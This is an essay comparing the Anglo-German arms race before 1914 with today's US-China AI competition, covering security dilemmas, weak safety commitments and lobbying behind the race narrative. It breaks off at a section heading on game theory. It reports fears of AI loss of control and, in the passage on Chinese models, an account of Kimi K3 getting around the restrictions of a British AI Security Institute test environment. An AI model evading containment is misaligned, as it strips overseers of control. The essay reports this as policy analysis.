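# The Arms Race Before 1914 as an Analogy for AI Development

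## The argument from 1914 and the background it needs

Between the late 1890s and the outbreak of the First World War in the summer of 1914, the great powers of Europe competed in warships, soldiers and war plans, each building up largely in response to the others. Several writers have compared that arms race to the current contest among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect a war between the United States and China, and others fear machines that nobody can stop once they have started. One version of the comparison concerns safety commitments, which are promises to limit, delay or add safeguards to a dangerous activity. AI companies publish these while building stronger models, much as European governments signed promises to limit war while they went on arming.

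### Europe before 1914

Two blocs divided the continent. Germany and Austria-Hungary signed a defensive alliance in 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. France, isolated since its defeat by Germany in 1871, concluded an alliance with Russia between 1891 and 1894. Britain stood outside both groups until it settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904, in the Entente Cordiale ("friendly understanding"), and with Russia in 1907. Neither settlement obliged Britain to fight, but over the next few years of diplomatic crises the three countries drew together into what contemporaries called the Triple Entente.

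The naval race began in 1898, when the German parliament passed the first of several laws to build a battle fleet. Britain outbuilt Germany, and from 1906 both sides counted their strength in dreadnoughts, the type of battleship that HMS *Dreadnought* introduced that year. In 1909 British campaigners demanded eight more with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Winston Churchill, a minister in a government that wanted to spend its money on welfare, joked about the result that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and everyone compromised on eight (The Japan Times, 2025).

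By 1912 the German government was turning back to its army. It passed laws in 1912 and 1913 to enlarge it, the second adding more than 100,000 men. The French parliament responded in 1913 by lengthening military service from two years to three, and in the summer of 1914 Russia adopted a programme to expand its peacetime army by about two-fifths by 1917. German generals treated 1917 as a deadline, after which they could no longer expect to win. Governments also used their armaments to bargain. Military Strategy Magazine lists the methods of this "armed diplomacy" as mobilising forces, holding manoeuvres near a rival's border, and speeding up arms programmes.

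On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary secured a promise of German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, calling up its reservists and beginning to move the army to its war positions by a prepared timetable. The German war plan required a quick victory over France, by way of Belgium, before the Russian army was ready. Germany therefore declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany that day.

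### The competitors in AI and their fears

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to be first to build more capable AI. The leading companies in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI trying to catch up. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models for anyone to download and run.

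American officials speak openly of an AI race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that recommendation and President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", as Quaranto notes in an essay on alternatives to the arms race.

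Evidence about China is harder to interpret. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He also accused Washington of militarising the technology. Gao sounded like a threatened rival, but he was speaking as a commentator, not for the government. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese sprint comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. American conduct is mixed too, since Washington has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. If Rendall and colleagues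 are right, the United States is racing against an opponent that has not yet started, though they warn that China may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

The competitors fear three outcomes. The first is that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. The second is war. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may each overrate their own chances and fight. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct them any longer. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as new.

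Inside the companies, the fear of being overtaken conflicts with the fear of losing control. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the race was "out of control". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

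These people work for the companies doing the scaling. Fortune's (2026) report on Coxon's resignation gives the usual justification that no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely and should get there first. A warning can even become a reason to accelerate. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's alarm seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

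### Security dilemmas, spirals and promises

Political scientists use the term *security dilemma* for a situation in which one side's defensive steps make the other side less secure, so that it responds in kind. Suppose one government enlarges its army because it fears an invasion. Its neighbour can see the new regiments but not the motive, and the regiments could equally be used to attack. The neighbour recruits as well, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Repeated rounds produce a *spiral*, in which mutual fear drives escalation even though neither side wants to attack. The French service law of 1913 and the German army law that prompted it fit this pattern if both governments were arming out of fear. If one of them wanted a war, the other was right to arm, and restraint would have been dangerous. Historians still disagree about whether Germany acted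 out of fear or wanted a war.

A security dilemma, in which the search for security produces insecurity, can arise in AI competition whether or not the competition is called an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review from 2025, finds that scholars tend to reject that label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general technology with many uses and not a weapon system, but they accept that an arms race in military AI is possible. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), on the European Union's AI law, argues that the competition can have the dynamics of a security dilemma even without an arms race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming lead that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants for it. China could see that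 lead as preparation for domination, even if Americans regard it as insurance.

In such a situation, the effect of a promise of restraint depends on how it is written. A *unilateral commitment* holds whatever rivals do. It can slow the company that makes it at once, but if rivals press on, that company may lose its place at the front, so the pressure to abandon the promise grows just as the promise begins to hold the company back. A *conditional commitment* holds only if a stated condition is met, for example that rivals do the same. This protects the company from that loss, but every party can sincerely offer to stop as soon as the others stop, and all of them can then continue indefinitely without breaking their word.

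Anthropic changed its own promise in February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the company now names fewer circumstances in which it would hold back the development or release of a potentially catastrophic model. A law could remove some of this difficulty, because it would bind every company in its territory. Amodei has since argued that the risks are now "clearly here" and that it is time for "more serious and binding regulation". But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, so the two governments would face the same problem.

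### Earlier uses of the comparison

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made the most famous recent version of this comparison in a May 2023 interview with *The Economist*. He said that the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War I situation", with little room for political concession on either side. Defence Connect's *At 100, Kissinger sees the rhyming nature of history* quotes him more fully and includes his reason, which was that China was acquiring real strategic capabilities and an economy that could compete, to some extent, with America's. According to Fortune's account of the interview, Kissinger also said that each country had convinced itself that the other was a danger.

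Kissinger was talking about power and diplomacy, with Taiwan as a likely flashpoint. In the interview, as Fortune (2023) quotes it, Kissinger said that confrontation between two such powers had historically been inevitable, but that the present was "not a normal circumstance". Kissinger gave AI and mutually assured destruction, the prospect that a nuclear war would ruin both sides, as reasons the present differs from the past. The remark therefore gives little support to a claim about AI companies, though it is easy to quote as if it did.

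In November 2026, James Lindsay summarised a conversation in which the historian Odd Arne Westad draws a similar parallel between states, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*. Westad points to shifting economic power, nationalism, and leaders who came to think that if war had to come, it had better come soon. Lindsay mentions AI only in passing, as something that puts some decisions beyond human reach.

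The word "entente" links the analogy more directly to an AI company. Amodei has proposed that democracies form an "entente" to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. He had already used the word in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, to mean a coalition that secures its own supply of chips, scales up quickly and holds adversaries back. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, objects to the word because of its "echoes of the pre-World War I alliance system". It argues that when the world is divided into two armed blocs, as it was in 1914, a small incident can become a general war because each ally pulls in the next. It also complains that Amodei considers neither this danger nor the security dilemma.

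The objection about the security dilemma is sound as far as it goes, because anyone who recommends a large lead for one side should explain how the other side will respond. The objection to the word "entente" is weaker. The Entente of 1904 began as a settlement of disputes between two old rivals, with no promise of military help, and became a bloc only later. A better lesson from that history might be that loose groupings can harden into blocs. Current Affairs also bases much of its case on the judgement that the United States threatens other countries more than China does, but a reader can reject that judgement and still worry about blocs. Amodei's position has also changed. Ferguson quotes Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace and for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

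The naval race has played a smaller part in research on AI governance. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) mentions the dreadnoughts in one sentence, as a classic case study, and does not develop the analogy.

In a Substack essay on AI as an existential threat, Roberts develops an argument from 1914 about loss of control, comparing the mobilisation plans to a software program. Generals wrote the timetables over decades, but Roberts argues that in July 1914 "the plans and timetables were in charge of the generals". That would give the fear of uncontrollable machines a kind of precedent. The likeness is loose, because a timetable has no goals and a minister could have refused to sign the order, despite the consequences.

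None of these writers applies the 1914 analogy to the safety staff of AI companies. Some critics, mostly in online forums, do accuse those staff of contributing to the race, but they tend to cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, and the excuse that someone worse would otherwise build it.

### The argument in six premises

No single text appears to state the whole argument about safety commitments and 1914. The reconstruction below combines the history with complaints that various critics have made about the AI race.

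1. Rivals reason alike about each other. Each assumes that the other will press ahead regardless, and concludes that holding back would only give away the lead.
2. Each step is defensive in the eyes of the people who take it.
3. Promises of restraint are real. People make them sincerely and often keep them, yet the pace of the build-up does not change.
4. People charged with restraint come to serve the effort. Their posts keep their names and change their function, a process this account calls *absorption*.
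5. Beliefs and plans harden, until leaders in a crisis can find no exit.
6. AI development shares these features.

Two conclusions can follow, one much stronger than the other. The *weak conclusion* is that safety commitments are not evidence that a race is slowing. The *strong conclusion* is that safety roles speed the race up. Safety roles are jobs, teams or companies whose stated purpose is to make AI development safer.

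The weak conclusion needs only the premise about promises and enough similarity between the two cases for that premise to apply to AI. Even so, the history supports a slightly weaker claim than the wording suggests. Commitments are *no* evidence of slowing only if they are just as likely in a race at full speed as in one that is losing pace. Europe before 1914 shows that sincere promises can accompany rapid escalation, so promises don't prove that a race is slowing, but some may still be evidence that it is. A company that delayed a valuable model under a unilateral commitment while its rivals released theirs would have given real evidence of restraint, whereas a conditional commitment whose condition nobody has met gives almost none.

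The strong conclusion is causal, so it requires a comparison with a race that had no safety roles. Showing that a safety team was absorbed into the effort is not enough, because the team could serve the effort faithfully without changing its speed. Safety-minded researchers might speed up the race by bringing skill that the companies would otherwise lack, or by reassuring the public and legislators who would otherwise demand limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) comes close to the second possibility. It argues that industry labs and organisations devoted to AI safety have promoted risk tolerances skewed by a supposed arms race, and have taken over a judgement that belongs to democratic debate. If so, people with a safety mandate have helped to loosen the standards, but this does not show that the technology arrived sooner as a result.

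There is also a respectable case for the opposite effect, which the blogger Dubach presents as the theory behind Anthropic. On this theory, a company that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise companies that care less will set it. At the frontier, it can hire the best researchers, publish its methods and speak to governments with authority, and rivals who see the methods working will copy them. This theory and the strong conclusion both start from the fact that a safety-minded company is building some of the most powerful models in the world. They disagree about whether its competitors will adopt its precautions or merely speed up to keep pace with it.

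The hardening of beliefs and plans explains why the race might end badly, though it supports neither conclusion. Someone could accept everything else in the list and still expect the AI race to fade out as a commercial rivalry.

Most outside criticism disputes the claim that AI development shares the features of 1914. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes situations where the incentives reward whoever comes first from those where people are simply racing. The importance of winning can excuse great risks to others, or giving up on coordination because rivals are supposedly immovable, only in the first kind of situation. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays that dispute the picture of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (Saran, 2026) reports a warning from the collection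 that this picture can become self-fulfilling.

That warning also applies to the argument from 1914. If it is presented as a story about how rivals misread one another, it gives both sides a reason to check their assumptions. If a reader learns only that the race is on and that promises do not slow it, the reader is treating the argument's first premise as advice on how to act.

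## How rivals read each other's intentions

The argument from 1914 assumes that each rival expects the other to press ahead regardless. Officials cannot observe a rival's intentions directly, so those in London and Berlin inferred them from ships, budgets and shipyards, and those in Washington and Beijing now infer them from chips, investment and speeches. Some of the naval inferences were badly wrong about numbers and dates, but the British were right that Germany was challenging them.

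### Tirpitz's risk theory

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took charge of the German Imperial Naval Office in 1897, wanted to deter Britain without the expense of outbuilding the Royal Navy. Under his "risk theory", Germany needed a battle fleet so strong that even the greatest sea power could not fight it without endangering "his own position in the world", as quoted by Bellin in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (2023). The Royal Navy might win such a war, but it could lose so many ships that France or Russia could then overpower it. According to the theory, a British government that understood this risk would avoid war and settle colonial and commercial disputes on terms that suited Germany.

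Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (battleships and the largest cruisers) for every three British ones, according to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). He thought this ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. The navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and the law of 1900 doubled the number to 38.

The plan had a weakness in its timing. The fleet could influence British policy only if British officials noticed it, and they were likely to notice it years before it was large enough to deter them. Tirpitz called this interval the "danger zone", during which Britain could build more ships, find allies, or attack. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would strike their fleet in harbour, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal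 Navy, did suggest such an attack to King Edward VII, who rejected it.

### Why the British saw a threat to their survival

Britain imported most of its food and kept a small army. An enemy that defeated its navy could starve the country, whereas Germany could lose every battleship and remain a great power on land. Churchill said in 1912 that a navy was a necessity for Britain but more of a luxury for Germany, which caused great offence there. In the early 1900s, Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, had warned the cabinet that the composition of the German fleet showed it was designed with a war against Britain in mind.

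Eyre Crowe, an official at the Foreign Office, gave the fullest statement of the British reasoning in a memorandum of January 1907. He considered whether Germany was deliberately seeking supremacy or was a rising state with confused policies and no clear aim. He concluded that the government did not have to decide, because a Germany with both the strongest army and the strongest navy would be equally dangerous in either case. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, thought this unfair to the Germans. He wrote that a foreigner reading British newspapers must see the British Empire as a giant with gouty fingers and toes stretching in every direction, who screamed whenever anyone came near.

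Crowe's rule of judging a rival by its strength rather than its motives is prudent, since motives can change faster than fleets. But anyone who follows it will treat a frightened rival the same as an ambitious one, which gives the frightened rival more reason to fear.

The British response defeated the risk theory. Bellin points out that Germany extorted no concessions and instead encouraged Britain to settle its quarrels with France and Russia, the two powers whose hostility to Britain the theory relied on. By 1912 Britain and France were coordinating their fleets. But the German threat was only one reason for those settlements, and it came to dominate British naval planning later than is usually assumed. Bönker finds that until well after 1906 the Admiralty was building mainly with France and Russia in mind, and with an eye to saving money. So for several years Germans were alarmed by a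 British fleet that was not chiefly directed at them.

### How HMS Dreadnought reset the count

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service at the end of 1906 with ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually carried four, and turbine engines that made it faster than any of them. Older battleships stood little chance against it, so Britain's long lead in them lost much of its value. Britain had one ship of the new type and its rivals had none, which meant a challenger had to match only what Britain built from then on.

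Critics accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's advantage. He had a reasonable defence, because the American and Japanese navies were already planning ships with similar armament and British yards could build faster than anyone else's. The new type was also expensive for Germany, which had to enlarge its docks and widen the Kiel Canal so that ships of that size could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. Germany did not finish the canal work until the summer of 1914.

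The German government decided to compete. Its navy bill of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the bill of 1908 raised this to four a year for the next four years. Britain's Liberal government, elected on a promise to economize, reduced its orders from three dreadnoughts in both 1906 and 1907 to two in 1908.

### The scare of 1909 in numbers

By early 1909 Britain had twelve dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or on order. A battlecruiser carried guns as big as a dreadnought's but had less armour, which made it faster. Germany had nine of these ships, and the four in that year's programme would make thirteen. Reginald McKenna, now the minister in charge of the navy, warned that Britain might lead by only 16 to 13 by 1911. According to Bellin, he feared that Germany would "probably have 21 big ships in commission in the spring of 1912".

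Under the German law the total would reach 21 only with the ships of the 1911 programme, and a German yard needed roughly three years to finish a dreadnought. McKenna was therefore assuming that Germany was secretly building faster than the law provided for. The Admiralty had some evidence for this. The arms manufacturer Krupp had enlarged its works for guns and gun mountings, which took longest to make and so limited how fast a navy could grow. Tirpitz had also promised contracts for two ships of the 1909 programme to private yards before parliament voted the money. He said he wanted to keep the yards busy and hold prices down, which seems to have been true, but in London the early promises looked like the start of a hidden programme.

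The cabinet first agreed to order four ships, with four more to follow if German shipbuilding made them necessary. George Wyndham, a Conservative member of parliament, coined the slogan "We want eight", which was taken up by newspapers and the Navy League, a pressure group for a larger fleet. In July the government confirmed the second four, partly because Austria-Hungary and Italy were planning dreadnoughts of their own. Australia and New Zealand agreed to pay for one battlecruiser each, so the scare produced ten ships in all.

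In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine such ships in service, against the 21 McKenna had feared. It had 13 at the end of that year, as Tirpitz had said it would. The table compares the forecasts and results with the ratio Tirpitz was aiming for.

| | British | German | German strength as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirpitz's target ratio | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| McKenna's warning for 1911 | 16 | 13 | 81% |
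| In service, spring 1912 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Built or building, 1914 | 45 | 26 | 58% |

The extra ships were not necessarily a waste, even though the forecast was wrong. If the government had ordered four ships instead of eight, Britain would have had sixteen to Germany's thirteen at the end of 1912. The German fleet would then have been 81 per cent the size of the British, well above the two-thirds at which Tirpitz expected his theory to work. McKenna had warned of this ratio, though he expected it about a year sooner. With all eight ships, and leaving aside New Zealand's, the ratio was 20 to 13, or 65 per cent. Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme in 1909, wrote in *The World Crisis*, his history of the war, that he had been right about the figures but "absolutely wrong in relation to the deep tides of destiny".

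Some of the information came from people with arms to sell. Herbert Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been telling the Admiralty about Krupp's expansion since 1906, and ministers questioned him shortly before the naval debate of 1909. His firm made heavy guns and mountings and was short of naval orders. Mulliner was right that Krupp had expanded, but the inference that Germany was using the new capacity to build dreadnoughts in secret was wrong. The shipbuilders, the armament firms and the Conservative opposition all stood to gain if people believed it. Bönker describes similar pressures in both Britain and Germany, where any large cut in shipbuilding would have hurt particular industries, and where politicians and the press had made the fleet a matter of national identity.

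Bönker thinks Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started, because Germany could not raise the money to keep up. German naval leaders would not admit this before 1914. According to the foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), a study of the dreadnought race as competitive strategy, one of its main lessons is that Britain won the battleship competition and still had to fight Germany.

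### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The corresponding question about AI is whether China's government is trying to build superintelligence first. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in discussions of AI safety: America must slow down before it builds something that escapes control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. He found that people who made this argument often began by saying they were not experts on China, so he interviewed a dozen people who were.

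Chinese policy documents give little support to the third step. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and other sectors and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer considers central control of computing power necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI, and Chinese officials have made no concerted move to establish it.

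Still, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that AI is now "far and away the technology" that Chinese leaders "care the most about". But he thinks that American observers ask whether every new result means AGI is close, while Chinese leaders do not start by assuming that it is.

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was committed to building AGI. Thompson thinks it is becoming less certain that China is not pursuing AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who describes himself as an outlier, told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal as DeepSeek and that other Chinese companies talk to investors about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs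 (2026) reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies have less to spend than American ones. According to Transformer, Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. China's lower spending on computing power is hard to interpret, mainly because it is short of chips. A government that did not believe in a race to superintelligence would spend less than America does, but so would one that believed in the race and could not buy the chips. The absence of a central computing programme is better evidence that China does not believe in the race, since the state could pool the chips it has.

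Chinese officials have also written about loss of control for longer than people in the American debate tend to assume. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, which said nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Guidelines of May 2026 require developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Xi Jinping, China's leader, said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

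In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. The journal did not call for a slowdown. Four days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail.

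A government can fear losing control of AI and still race to build it, as several American executives do, so the Chinese statements are weak evidence of how fast China is trying to move. They are evidence against the belief that Beijing ignores the danger and would never discuss it. China's spending and plans are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the state wants to use AI everywhere and that Chinese companies want to catch up with the best American models. As of late 2026, they do not show a national sprint to superintelligence.

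### The lobbying behind the race narrative

Rendall and colleagues draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a Chinese AI race comes "almost entirely" from US-associated actors. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race, and warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely.

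Many of the reported warnings about China came from companies that wanted something from the American government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, while they were questioning him about a privacy scandal. The data company Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large Pentagon contracts in the same period. In 2024 a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer collects these cases and counts more than thirty mentions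 of China in OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan.

Companies have used the rivalry between the United States and China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has cited it in favour of export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business or outlook, so the rivalry itself explains little about which policy each company supports.

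Transformer's article also discloses interests of its own. Its author wrote the underlying research paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and the publication's main funder also gave money to two think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of containing China. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The documented lobbying is extensive, but "almost entirely" is a claim about everyone who tells the story, and American cases cannot establish it when some of those people, such as Liang, were not speaking to an American audience.

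A commercial motive does not make a warning false. Mulliner was selling guns when he warned that Krupp had expanded, but Krupp really had expanded. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry with earlier groups that had privileged information about a foreign threat and a private interest in exaggerating it. It is sensible to check which parts of such a group's account other people can confirm.

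### The case for concern, and how it looks from Beijing

Those who worry about China can reply with an argument like Crowe's, that capability is dangerous whatever the motive. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He fears that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies avoid, and that even if they escaped disaster, the Chinese government could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore concludes that American companies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

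Chinese models are good enough to make this a practical worry. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), making it the largest model that anyone can download, according to Chen and Gu (2026) in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chorzempa adds that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, who leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and expect to borrow the results. If he is right, they could reach dangerous capabilities soon after the leaders without any national plan to do so. Since 2017, China has also had the declared goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

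Bauschard asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had better robots and more AI in its factories, and neither advantage would bring military domination without energy, minerals, manufacturing and trained units. He proposes asking whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, and how long it would last. These are fair questions, because a lead in AI is harder to measure than a naval one was for the Admiralty, which could count hulls and knew roughly what a dreadnought could do to an older ship. Sheehan thinks the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either of them a decisive strategic advantage.

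Chinese officials make similar inferences about America. The Straits Times reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September 2026 that the strongest American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services. He wanted AI security tightened across the board. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in the same newspaper, describes Beijing as dismissing American talk of extinction as "fearmongering" and worrying more that people will use AI to tear society apart. Beijing thus suspected a manoeuvre in a warning that the Americans meant sincerely.

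American policy gave Chinese officials reasons for suspicion. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington's general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022, and sweeping export controls followed in October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese responses make each other harsher and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. The American AI plan of 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, one Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures.

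Each side may also look for the wrong signs of the other's progress. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose work Thompson cites, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. China is strong in robotics but short of chips, and the reverse is true of America. If each country's expectations reflect the strengths it already has, an American analyst who finds no giant Chinese computing cluster may be reassured for a bad reason, and a Chinese analyst could make the corresponding mistake about American robotics.

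### Two races that began from mistaken beliefs

In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, took about 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort because it would have taken too long and used materials the army needed. When some Allied scientists learned this in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

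The "missile gap" was an American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence officers predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, and it continued the build-up even after a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones.

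The scare of 1909 only partly resembles these cases. Germany had no bomb programme worth racing in 1942, and the Soviet Union had passed up the chance to build an early missile fleet, but Tirpitz really was building against Britain, though the British were wrong about his speed. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. The first Soviet atomic bomb came in 1949, years before American officials expected it. In the two mistaken races, learning the truth did not stop the programmes, because by then they had money, staff and purposes of their own. An assessment of the rival is therefore most useful before a crash programme starts.

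### Telling a spiral from a response to a real challenger

In a spiral, each side builds because the other does, so if one side eases off, the other should eventually ease off too. A challenger has an aim that requires more power, so it will treat a rival's restraint as an opportunity. A challenger can also be motivated by fear. Tirpitz feared for Germany's future, but he sought to protect it by making Britain give way, so British reassurance would not have satisfied him.

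The Liberal government's naval cuts inadvertently tested whether Germany would match British restraint. British orders fell from three dreadnoughts in 1907 to two in 1908, but in 1908 the German parliament raised its rate from three to four. The German naval laws of 1898 and 1900 also suggest that Germany was not simply reacting to Britain, since they came well before Britain was building chiefly against Germany. Skold treats such contests as asymmetric from the start, with one state trying to keep a dominant position and another concentrating its more limited resources on taking it. The cuts were an imperfect test, however, because Britain was still far ahead, had just introduced a more powerful type of ship, and had reached settlements with France and Russia that made many Germans feel surrounded. By 1909, the race also had features of a spiral, as Germans feared an attack and the British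 feared a secret German fleet.

Historians still disagree about how serious a challenge Germany posed to British naval power. Bönker notes that specialists on German policy continue to stress the threat's seriousness, while many historians of the Royal Navy think the rivalry with Germany mattered less to British planning than people once believed.

Several observations would help to settle the same question about China:

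- The state could start pooling the country's advanced chips for one training programme. A plan to spread AI through industry does not need this, and a sprint to superintelligence probably does.
- Leading researchers could stop publishing, and companies could stop releasing their best models. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A government that thought it was close to a decisive weapon would hardly let Moonshot give Kimi K3 away, although a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to do so.
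- Chinese programmes could grow mainly after American steps such as new export controls, which would suggest a spiral, or keep to a timetable of their own, as Tirpitz's did.
- Beijing could accept or refuse limits that outsiders can check and that cost it something. A state that is mainly afraid has reason to accept them if they bind its rival as well.

Other signs, such as new data centres, better models and executives who talk about AGI, would also appear in an ordinary commercial rivalry, so they should change few minds. The most informative test would be to watch how Chinese developers respond to a long American slowdown that they can verify, but no American government has yet been willing to try it.

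## Models of how mutual fear drives escalation

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows that doubt alone can draw two parties that both want peace into a spiral of arming against each other, even when both reason correctly. Its models reduce governments and companies to a few numbers, so they cannot show what any real rival wants. They help identify which facts about a rival matter and when a promise of restraint could change the rival's conduct.

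### The trust game

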